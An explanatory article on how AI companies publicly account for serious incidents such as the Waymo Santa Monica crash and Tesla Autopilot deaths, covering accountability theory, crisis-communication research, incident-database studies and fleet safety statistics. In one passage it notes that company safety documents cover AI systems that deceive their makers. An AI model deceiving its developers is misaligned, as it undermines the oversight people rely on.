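# How AI companies publicly explain serious incidents, and what their statements show about accountability

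## What counts as an incident, an account and accountability

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in a death, an injury or some other serious harm, the company behind it usually makes a public statement. This may be a blog post, a few sentences sent to a reporter or a long technical report. Some companies deny that their product was at fault, while others blame the user, point to the product's good overall record, promise a fix or apologise. Sociologists and communication researchers studied such explanations for decades before AI companies had to give any, and scholars of government have set out what an organisation must do, beyond explaining itself, to count as accountable.

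On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that Waymo told regulators her injuries were minor. Five days after the crash, the company published its own account. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as writing that its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before hitting her. Waymo also compared the car with a model of a fully attentive human driver.

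The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, begins its account earlier. In its preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car lets a passenger out at the stop sign in front of the school, turns left, drives north with nobody inside and hits the girl as she crosses mid-block. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), which regulates vehicle safety, listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby at drop-off time.

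None of this contradicts the speeds Waymo gave, and the car was below the 25 mph that the NTSB noted for that stretch of road. But starting the account outside the school, rather than when the girl appears, changes the question from how quickly the car reacted to whether 17 mph was already too fast.

### Incidents and the parties to them

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to death, injury, major loss or a violation of someone's rights, or nearly did. Legal definitions vary. The system need not have been at fault, so the Santa Monica crash counts whether or not a better driver could have avoided hitting the girl.

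The developer is the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. The user is the person who drives with it, talks to it or acts on its output. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Waymo is when it runs its own cars. When an airline puts another firm's chatbot on its website, the airline is the deployer, the other firm is the developer and the customers are the users. The victim may be none of these, such as a child hit by a self-driving car while crossing the road.

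With so many parties involved, people can disagree about whom to blame. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 58 American consumers a newspaper report about a service company's failed chatbot, with arguments for blaming the company, its customers, the developer or the chatbot itself. The participants reached no clear consensus.

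### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences as a result. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single person such as a journalist. Bovens had officials and public agencies in mind, but the definition fits a company just as well.

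The obligation may be formal, like a summons, or informal, so long as the actor feels bound to come forward. The actor must explain its own conduct to a particular forum, which for Bovens rules out propaganda and general information for the public. The forum must be able to question the actor and challenge the explanation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a court that hears a company's case and clears it has still held it to account. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, the NTSB cannot fine a carmaker or order a recall, but NHTSA can order a recall and can draw on the NTSB's findings.

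A press statement on its own covers only the explaining part of accountability. The company decides whether to issue it, when, and what to include. It isn't addressed to anyone in particular, so no specific person or body has the standing to object that a question went unanswered, and no judgement follows. Bovens calls this "a monologue without engagement".

Bovens partly accepts the press and the public as forums, since he allows that the media can act as informal ones and counts a ruined reputation as a consequence. A company that takes hard questions at a press conference is therefore giving an account in a fuller sense than one that posts a paragraph and stops answering email. But reporters can't compel a company to answer, as a regulator like NHTSA can. On 28 January 2026, the day Waymo published its statement, it also filed a crash report required by a standing NHTSA order. NHTSA opened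 a formal evaluation of the crash.

People also use "accountability" to praise a general willingness to act openly and fairly. Executives who promise to "take accountability" usually mean something like this. In a later paper, Bovens argued that distinguishing this sense from a narrower one, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account, would clear up some of the confusion. The narrower sense is the useful one for judging companies, because an outsider can check whether the arrangement exists.

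### Excuses, justifications and image repair

The study of such explanations goes back to the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968), whose paper *Accounts* defined an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". The behaviour can be the speaker's own or someone else's, so the definition can cover a company explaining what its software did. Scott and Lyman divided accounts into excuses and justifications. A soldier who admits to killing but says the enemy deserved it is giving a justification, which accepts responsibility but denies wrongdoing. A soldier who agrees that killing is wrong but claims to have been following orders is making an excuse.

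Scott and Lyman listed four common excuses: accident, lack of knowledge or free will, biological drives and scapegoating. Companies can use all of these except biological drives. Scott and Lyman observed that the excuse of accident works because any one person has few accidents of the same kind, and someone who keeps having them becomes known as clumsy. Ignorance is also a limited excuse, because people expect some foresight from one another and seldom believe "I didn't know" from a person who knew the victim well. By the same reasoning, a developer with years of logs showing how people use its product can hardly claim to be surprised by foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have expected.

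*Accounting for organizational misconduct* turns the distinction into a grid based on whether the actor admits that the act did some net harm and whether the actor admits responsibility. A concession, or in plainer language an apology, admits both, and a denial admits neither. An excuse admits the harm but not the responsibility, while a justification admits responsibility but not net harm. The word "net" matters for AI companies because a company can concede one injury and still argue that its product prevents more harm than it causes.

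William Benoit's *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (1997) describes how an accused company can defend itself. He argues that an accusation damages a company only if the audience believes both that the company was responsible and that the act was offensive, so the company can challenge either belief. It can deny the act or shift the blame. It can evade responsibility by pleading provocation, lack of information or control, accident or good intentions. It can make the act seem less offensive by playing it down, praising itself, putting the act in a more favourable context, attacking the accuser or compensating the victim. Benoit's remaining strategies are corrective action and what he calls mortification, which means confessing and asking forgiveness.

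Corrective action doesn't fit on the grid, because a company can fix something without admitting anything. After an unknown person poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller, its makers denied responsibility for the deaths, rightly in Benoit's view, but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

W. Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory predicts that the best response for protecting an organisation's reputation depends on how much responsibility the public already assigns to it. The public assigns very little after a natural disaster or product tampering, somewhat more after a technical failure, and a great deal after human error or deliberate misconduct. A record of similar crises raises the blame. Coombs groups the responses as deny (there is no crisis, or the organisation has nothing to do with it), diminish (the crisis is less bad than it looks, or was beyond the organisation's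 control) and rebuild (compensation or a full apology), and advises managers to accept more responsibility as the blame grows. He does not recommend a full apology for every crisis, because in the experiments behind the theory, a full apology for an accident protected a reputation no better than an excuse combined with concern for the victims, and it costs more. Since technical error draws far less blame than human error under this theory, a company has a reputational reason to attribute a failure to its software rather than to its managers' decisions.

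Jimenez Barreto and colleagues also tested blame-shifting on 586 Americans, who read about a fictitious airline's chatbot failure and then the airline's reply. Every reply blamed customers, and half also expressed empathy for them. With empathy, the airline's reputation scored about 4.3 on a seven-point scale, whoever the news story had blamed. Without it, the score was 3.96 when the story blamed customers and 3.46 when it blamed the airline, the developer or the chatbot. Empathy therefore helped the airline's reputation even though the airline still denied responsibility. The test did not include an investigator or court deciding who was at fault. In *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016) criticised studies of denial for this omission.

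The moves that AI companies make most often fall into the grid as follows.

| Move | What the company argues | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| Overall statistics | The system does less harm than the alternative | Justification |
| Blaming the user | The driver or customer ignored the rules | Denial if the user is the whole cause, excuse if only part of it |
| Beta label | The product was still in testing and users knew it | Excuse |
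| "Isolated case" | The failure was a rare accident | Excuse |
| "It only advises" | A human made the decision | Excuse, or denial if the company disclaims all influence |
| Apology | We did this and it was wrong | Apology |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. Scott and Lyman treat scapegoating as an excuse, while Benoit, like Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, classes blame-shifting as denial. It is sensible to call it an excuse if the company accepts some share of the cause, and denial if it accepts none. Citing overall statistics is similar to "assertion of benefit", which *Public accounts* found to be one of the main justifications in letters to newspapers defending Native American symbols for sports teams. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver belongs with overall statistics too, although it concerned a single crash rather than the whole fleet. Condolences are not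 an apology, because a company can be sorry that someone died without conceding that it did anything wrong.

### Four questions for any statement

Knowing the type of an account does not settle whether it is any good. Four questions help with that.

One test of a company's account is whether it gives the unfavourable facts. Benoit recounts that after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an Exxon official told a radio network that the company had counted just 300 birds and 70 otters, when Alaska had retrieved the bodies of tens of thousands of sea birds. The gap between a company's account and the record can be much smaller. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that a week after Walter Huang died in a Tesla in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla wrote that he had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning" earlier in the drive. The IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk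 of partial automation* (2018) says the NTSB counted two visual alerts and one audible one over nearly 19 minutes of continuous use of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla and the NTSB agreed that the car did not detect Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds. But three warnings in 19 minutes is fewer than Tesla's wording suggested.

An accountable statement names the company's own part in the incident. Exxon tried to blame the Valdez oil spill on the ship's captain. Benoit argued that Exxon had hired the captain and given him the command, so at best it shared the responsibility. For an AI product, the company's part is its design decisions, such as how fast a car may drive past a school or how long a driver may go without touching the wheel before the system disengages.

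Whether an outsider can check a company's account depends on access to the data behind it. Tesla based its claims about Huang on computer logs, and Waymo based its claims on its car's recordings. Federal investigators can obtain such data. A newspaper reader can look up the method of a peer-reviewed model, but would need the recordings to rerun the model for a particular crash.

One test of accountability is whether the company commits itself to something verifiable. After its long-distance service failed in New York, AT&T said it would spend billions on reliability over the next few years. Few customers could have confirmed that spending, but anyone in a pharmacy could see whether Tylenol had new packaging.

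A company can do well or badly on the four questions whether or not it was at fault, because guilt is only one influence on what it says. Scott and Lyman describe excuses as vocabularies that a society has already approved, so a company's account is much better evidence of which reasons it expects the audience to accept than of why it acted as it did. Benoit notes that lawyers may steer a client away from certain strategies, and that an apology can invite lawsuits. A company may also be silent because an investigation is open. For example, firms that join an NTSB inquiry as parties agree not to release its findings on their own. A warm apology may partly reflect advice from the crisis-management literature.

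Sometimes the facts are not yet known. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. A month later, the NTSB concluded that the driver had overridden the software by pushing the accelerator to full speed, Condon reported for the Associated Press in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). If Tesla had flatly denied fault on the day of the crash, many people would have seen the denial as automatic, but the NTSB's finding would later have supported it. NHTSA was still examining the crash when that finding came out.

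## What companies usually say after an incident

When an AI failure reaches the press, the company behind it comments in a little under half of cases and compensates someone in about one in twenty. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm*, reached these figures by working through 1,060 entries in AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of AI incidents and controversies. They read a sample of 200 to draw up ten kinds of action that people take after a harm. Then they had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, mark which of the ten appeared in each entry's summary and linked articles. The counts for the AI companies themselves were:

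| What the company did | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Made a public statement | 489 | 46.1% |
| Changed the system's design | 109 | 10.3% |
| Removed content or recalled a product | 97 | 9.2% |
| Investigated | 72 | 6.8% |
| Paid compensation | 53 | 5.0% |
| Discontinued a product or feature | 39 | 3.7% |
| Changed a policy | 29 | 2.7% |

Across incidents caused by companies, individuals or public bodies, a responsible party made a statement in 51% of cases, 6% led to compensation, and 4% led to a product or feature being discontinued.

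The 51% figure counts very different kinds of statements. Tesla released vehicle logs suggesting that a driver had caused a crash. Moodbeam, a startup accused of monitoring workers' emotions, defended its product as a way to support remote staff. Air Canada conceded that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised an update. The figure therefore measures how often someone made a statement, but not how much responsibility they accepted. Many of the repository's entries are also far from serious, since it includes a selfie app's offensive beauty filter alongside fatal crashes.

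Xiao and colleagues conclude that the parties responsible are more inclined to manage perceptions than to correct what went wrong. That may be right, but the method exaggerates the difference. A newspaper usually prints the company's comment in the same story as the harm, while a software change six weeks later may never make the news, as the researchers acknowledge. The coding adds some uncertainty too. On a test set of 200 incidents, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions, and errors at that rate matter most for rare actions. If the model had wrongly marked compensation in just 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases would be false.

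*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied a different database, the AI Incident Database, whose editors have tagged responses since early 2023. Only 48 of its 962 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response, about a tenth of that 51%. The editors defined a response as a public, official reply from the developer or deployer, but when the researchers read the 163 tagged reports, only five fitted that definition. Many of the others recorded what parents, police or legislators had done. Twenty-one of them concerned one case, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, and nobody knew who had made the images.

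The two percentages differ so much largely because they measure different things. Xiao and colleagues counted any comment in a linked article, including replies to reporters' requests. Richards and colleagues looked for companies that came forward on their own. Their figure of five is probably too low even for that, since it depends on what editors happened to tag, and they could easily have missed a full explanation on a company's own blog.

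Companies that replied to reporters often blamed a third party or the user. After *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher's spokesperson said an outside supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. When a hospital found that a sepsis prediction algorithm made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

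Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had tweeted racist and antisemitic remarks within 24 hours of its release. A security robot company issued a "Field Incident Report" after one of its machines collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged on social media that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. None of these companies could plausibly have denied what had happened. All three promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what the companies had learned. They also object to the Tay post calling Twitter "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users. The post presented Microsoft's decision to test a chatbot on the general public as the obvious next step, although that decision was what was in dispute.

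Richards and colleagues found that responses were less common when a single company both built and ran the system, even though it is clear whom to ask in those cases. Such companies were involved in 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response. That 33% is about 16 incidents, so it is a hint at most.

### Why denial looks rare

*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of responses to AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries, each a single news article, from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which supplied 7,027 of them. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, listed the responses mentioned in each article, then assigned each list up to five labels from a set of 32. In total, 6,893 articles received 23,994 labels, of which 288 were for denial and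 defensive behaviour.

The denial label makes up 288 of the 23,994 labels, or 1.2%. Articles had three or four labels on average, and each could receive the denial label only once, so 288 articles had it, or 4.2% of those classified. The 4.2% isn't quite a share of incidents, because the same event can appear in all three databases and the researchers did not remove duplicates.

Still, 4.2% seems low to a reader of company statements, and the definition may be one reason. Popchanovska and colleagues use the label only when a responsible party publicly rejects responsibility, denies the harm or refuses to act, or when a news source reports that it is stalling or staying silent. They exclude companies that dispute particular technical claims while fixing the problem, as well as defences raised in litigation, which they classify as court action.

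The Air Canada case shows how this affects the numbers. When the misinformed customer took his case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The argument was a clear denial of responsibility, but these rules treat it as part of the litigation and leave it out of the denial total. Labels for court and law-enforcement action came to 1,635, nearly six times the number for denial. Many of these concern prosecutions or lawyers who filed invented citations, but they also include every company that fought a lawsuit.

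It can be hard to tell a disputed fact from a denial. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority, but said it believed it complied with European privacy law. Popchanovska and colleagues treat that statement as a defensive response accompanying a fix. Another researcher could reasonably call it a dispute over a specific claim and leave it out of that category.

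However, GPT-5-mini's instructions for the labelling step contained only the names of the 32 categories, not these rules, and the two people who checked its work had the same list. The exclusions therefore describe what the researchers wanted the label to mean, but cannot by themselves explain why the model used it so seldom. The model could also apply the label oddly. When a protester interrupted a company event and an AI executive answered "I heard your protest, thank you", the model labelled the reply a denial.

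The earlier step, in which the model listed the responses, is a more likely cause. The instructions were to list "mitigation and corrective actions", such as steps to contain, investigate or remedy the harm. They also allowed "public-response actions", but a model could reasonably leave out a flat denial of wrongdoing because it doesn't mitigate anything. Another 2,803 articles were excluded from the count at this step because the model found no response in them. Some of those may have described a company whose only response was a denial.

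People also disagree about what counts as a denial. In a check of 300 articles, one annotator used the label 32 times and the other 30 times, but they agreed on only 20. GPT-5-mini used it 25 times, which suggests that it misses some denials that people would catch. The sample deliberately over-represented rare labels, so it can't be used to correct the figure of 288.

### What news reports and language models leave out

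All of these counts rest mainly on journalism. Reporters cover lawsuits, fines and settlements more readily than engineering work, and they rarely write about a company that says nothing. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted denial, a category meant to include stalling and non-response. Richards and colleagues add that news outlets favour surprising or controversial cases, that nearly all the articles in their database are in English, and that a handful of editors submitted hundreds of them.

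Popchanovska and colleagues also used only one article per entry, usually the first that the database had linked, so they could have missed later statements. Waymo, for example, published its account of the Santa Monica crash five days after the event, so an article from the first four days could not have quoted it. If a company denied fault at first and conceded it a year later, the same method would miss the concession.

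Language models used to extract company responses from articles can drop the source's hedging or attribution, turning "the company said it had removed the feature" into "the company removed the feature". Popchanovska and colleagues had a second model compare 375 extracted responses with the original articles. It rated 87% of them faithful, and most of the unfaithful ones had this kind of error. The error is serious in research on corporate accounts because the truth of the company's claim is often in doubt.

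The most common label in all three databases was for investigating the incident, with 2,250 uses, and an announced investigation counts as much as a finished one. Xiao and colleagues describe how the head of Figma, a design software company, ordered an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying existing designs. The company never fully disclosed the findings, but the review would still count as one investigation.

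### How audiences react

We can't tell whether a type of statement works from how often companies use it. Prahl and Goh (2021) compared 23 AI failures with the companies' replies and the press coverage that followed. They found that several standard crisis communication strategies could also be effective for AI, while others tended to fail. They also noticed a newer strategy, in which a company takes advantage of uncertainty over who is accountable for an AI system. With 23 cases, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a reply from the effect of the failure, since a mild incident will probably get milder coverage whatever the company says.

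Experiments can separate the two, and they suggest why the newer strategy might work. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on whether people judge a brand less harshly when software, rather than a person, makes a mistake. In a preliminary test, 403 online workers from the United States and elsewhere read about an investment firm. Some read that an error by either a computer program or a financial manager had cost customers money. The firm's average rating was 4.55 when the program had erred and 3.63 when the manager had. When the story included no error, the software-run and human-run versions of the firm received about the same ratings.

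In another test, the researchers told 157 Americans about an electronics retailer whose fundraising advertisement had called Covid-19 the "Chinese virus". One group read that managers had designed the advertisement, and the other that computer algorithms had. Both groups read that the retailer had apologised and changed the wording. Participants could then give up to 150 cents of their pay to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Those who had read about algorithms gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents for those who had read about managers.

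Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain the difference by how much of a mind people think the source of the mistake has. In a further experiment, 251 people read about a real recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with a cruise control defect. On seven-point scales, they rated an algorithm as less able than employees to think, plan and tell right from wrong (3.65 against 4.87), and as less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11). Their opinion of the brand was higher when the mistake was an algorithm's than when it was employees' (4.59 against 4.17), but the gap was smaller than in the investment story.

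This fits the prediction from Coombs's theory that blaming the software hurts a company less than blaming its staff. But the leniency has limits. Even people who read that algorithms had designed the Covid-19 advertisement rated human involvement in the error at 5.81 out of 7, slightly below the 6.29 in the other group. They seem to have recognized that someone at the retailer had chosen to use the software and approved its output.

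The advantage also shrinks as the software becomes more like a person. Reactions were harsher when the algorithm had a human name or other humanlike traits, when it learned from data, when its task required judgement, and when it interacted with customers. A modern chatbot usually has all four features, so the advantage is probably smaller for a company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice than for one with a faulty pricing formula.

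*When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), the researchers' summary for managers, recommends publicising that technology supervises an algorithm, because consumers react less negatively when it does. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks quotes Srinivasan on human supervision: "If you're using humans, it may be wiser to not publicize it." This follows from the data as marketing advice, but it is awkward for accountability, because whether a person was supposed to be watching, and what that person did, are among the first things an investigator would want to know.

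None of these experiments tested what happens when a company blames its own AI. Participants learned that the algorithm had made the mistake, and no one disputed it. A real company that blames its AI invites questions about who built and tested the system, and a later investigation may answer them. The airline experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues did use company replies, but all of them blamed the customers.

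A company can also leave the apology to its chatbot. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studies the apologies that chatbots generate after biased answers, factual errors and fabrications. The researchers asked users whether they preferred a formulaic apology, one that explains the error or one that expresses empathy, and why. They also ask whether a system without emotions or moral agency can offer meaningful repair. Even if users welcome the wording, nobody at the company has admitted anything, and the user has no one to go back to for an explanation.

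### How companies define safety and share out responsibility

Companies also make statements about harm that don't respond to a particular incident. In *What is Safety*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to study how the companies define safety and who they say has to provide it. They collected the top search results for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", finishing in July 2025. The analysis is interpretive, so other readers might weigh the same passages differently.

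In these documents, safety covers problems ranging from biased answers to bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. The companies describe it as a continuous process of testing, monitoring and correction that no developer can complete before release. They have good technical reasons for that view, since users do things that testers don't anticipate. The same view also lets a company describe a later failure as one more lesson in the process. Microsoft had already written about Tay in much the same terms.

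The companies take on much of the responsibility through safeguards, internal committees and tests before release. Google calls companies and developers "the frontline of defense from bad actors". But the companies also expect users to follow the usage policies and not to trust the output too much, and governments to supply guidance and rules. De and colleagues contrast these responsibilities with accountability, in Bovens's sense, for harm that has already happened, and find that the documents are vague about it. OpenAI, for example, writes that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which doesn't give any particular injured person the right to an explanation.

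Google does address legal liability, recommending that governments be cautious because the wrong rules might assign blame unfairly or hold back innovation. It says they should change the general framework only after research has shown that existing contract, tort and other law has failed. De and colleagues see this as part of an effort to limit outside constraints. It can also be read as simply saying that ordinary courts should decide who pays. Whether that is good enough depends on whether injured people can get the evidence they need to win, and the company usually holds the logs.

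## Statistics about overall benefit

The company that holds the logs of a crash also holds the mileage of its whole fleet, so it can reply to a question about one victim with a figure about millions of miles. As a justification, an aggregate-benefit statistic of this kind needs three premises:

1. The system causes less harm per unit of exposure than the alternative. Exposure means the miles, users or decisions by which one divides the harms to get a rate.
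2. The comparison is like with like.
3. A good overall record answers a question about this particular harm.

Companies usually state only the first and leave readers to supply the rest.

### One death in 130 million miles

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot steering, drove under a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway. Tesla learned on 29 June that NHTSA was opening an evaluation. The next day it published a post, "A Tragic Loss", which WRAL TechWire reprinted. Tesla wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with one death every 94 million miles across all vehicles in the United States. It noted that Autopilot was still in beta, but claimed that the system, when overseen by the driver, brought "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving.

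The Christian Science Monitor, in *How safe is Tesla Autopilot?*, calculated that Tesla was implicitly claiming Autopilot was 38% safer, meaning 38% more miles per death, or 28% fewer deaths per mile. In July, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told a *Fortune* journalist by email that if every car had Autopilot, it would save about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year.

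All of this rested on a single death. Fatal crashes are so rare that the same cars could easily have had no deaths over that distance, or two, by chance. Statisticians usually account for this by treating the count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare, independent events, and finding which true rates fit what happened. If the expected number of deaths over the 130 million miles had been below 0.025, the chance of seeing any would have been less than 2.5%, and if it had been above 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none would have been less than 2.5%. Dividing both limits by the mileage gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

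The national rate at the time, 1.06 per 100 million, is well inside that range. Based on this evidence, Autopilot could have been anywhere from fifty times safer than the average American vehicle to four times more dangerous. Tesla may have had other data to support the words "statistically significant", but the data on deaths could not. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016), published the same day as Tesla's post, included a comment that one death was too little data for a meaningful statement.

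The figure was fragile because it was based on one death. A driver in China had died in a Tesla in January 2016, and his father later sued, alleging that Autopilot was on. Counting his death would make two in 130 million miles, or one every 65 million, which is worse than the national average.

A few months earlier, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation had calculated how much driving is needed to support such a claim. If an automated car is exactly as deadly as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet must therefore drive about 275 million miles with no deaths before anyone can be 95% confident that it is no worse than human drivers. Proving that it is better by a modest margin takes billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish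 safety in advance, because existing fleets would need decades or centuries to drive that far.

Tesla had logged less than half of the 275 million miles, and there had been one death. In *How Safe Is Tesla Autopilot?* (2016), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, took the company's numbers as entirely accurate and still judged that Tesla had a very long way to go to show that Autopilot was as safe as a normal vehicle.

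### Which roads, which cars and what counts as a crash

More miles would not have made Tesla's comparison fair, because the two figures differed in much more than the use of Autopilot. The figure of 94 million miles covers old cars, motorcycles and heavy trucks, on icy lanes as well as interstates, and includes pedestrian deaths. Tesla's figure came from nearly new luxury saloons whose drivers mostly switched Autopilot on where driving was easy.

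The Truth About Cars' *Musk's Math* (2016) made these objections and then compared Autopilot with a different benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counts driver deaths per million registered vehicles per year. Its average of 28 equals about one death per 428 million miles. By October 2016 Tesla had one death per 111 million Autopilot miles, if the Chinese case is counted, so on this benchmark Autopilot looked about four times as dangerous as average instead of 28% safer. This comparison is also flawed, because it rests on two deaths and the IIHS measure leaves out everyone but drivers.

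In January 2017, NHTSA, Tesla's regulator, closed its investigation of the Brown crash without finding a defect. It reported that crashes severe enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the installation of Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. This comparison was far better designed than Tesla's own, because it covered the same models before and after a software update. Tesla cited the 40% in March 2018, in the post where it described the warnings Walter Huang had received before he died.

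Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data and published its re-analysis in February 2019. Tesla had supplied records for 43,781 cars, but most had incomplete mileage around the time Autosteer was installed. If ten crashes happen over ten million miles and four million of those miles are missing, the crash rate looks two-thirds higher than it was. Most of the missing miles were from before installation, which made the earlier period look more dangerous than it was. Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage, and among them the crash rate rose by 59% after installation.

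The 59% is not a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either. Tesla objected that the firm had excluded most of the cars, and the remaining 13% may indeed not represent the whole fleet. But the re-analysis did show that the data could not support the 40% figure. NHTSA had already backed away from that figure in May 2018, saying that it had made only a cursory comparison and had not assessed whether Autosteer was in use when the cars crashed. Tesla was repeating NHTSA's number, though neither had established that Autosteer reduced crashes by 40%.

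From October 2018 Tesla published safety figures every quarter. In the first set, Teslas went 3.34 million miles between crashes with Autopilot on and 1.92 million without it, while the average American vehicle went 492,000. Teslas driven by hand were therefore doing nearly four times better than average, which reflects the cars, their owners and the counting method more than Autopilot. Tesla has since specified that it counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint fires, whereas the national figure includes any crash reported to police. For the third quarter of 2025 the figures were 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, 993,000 without it and 702,000 for the average American vehicle. Most of the gap was now between Teslas on Autopilot and Teslas driven by hand. Road type matters most in that comparison, because people use Autopilot mainly on highways and drive themselves through junctions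 and car parks.

### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo's fleet figures avoid many of these problems. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its fleet had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car to take over in difficult situations. The company compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that people never report to the police. Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, with results for up to 56.7 million miles, and the company posts the underlying crash and mileage files for public download.

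Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars were in three, a reduction of 95%. This result is clear even under the calculation that showed a statistic based on Tesla's single death to be almost meaningless. Three observed crashes are compatible with a true figure of up to about nine, which would still be a reduction of roughly 85%.

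Independent researchers have reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the IIHS, used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Those reports include trivial contacts that no human driver would mention, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, so three researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, 159 met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Driverless Waymos had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a 68% reduction (95% interval about 60% to 75%).

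| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Reduction in injury crashes, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Reduction in injury crashes, all cities | 82% | 81% |

The two human benchmarks for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy districts where its cars work and adds unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area and police reports alone. Both choices are defensible and both produce a large reduction, so the two studies together are much stronger evidence than either alone. A reader who saw only one could not tell how much the benchmark depends on its maker's decisions.

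Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, though this rested on two crashes. There were too few pedestrian and cyclist collisions to draw conclusions. The single pedestrian crash was compatible with a rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Waymo's own larger count is much more informative, with seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, but no outside group has yet checked it in the same way. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

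Several researchers remain unconvinced for other reasons, which Zipper (2026) collected for Bloomberg in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan pointed out that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Both benchmarks partly address this by excluding freeways, but they still include fast arterial roads. In the IIHS sample, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

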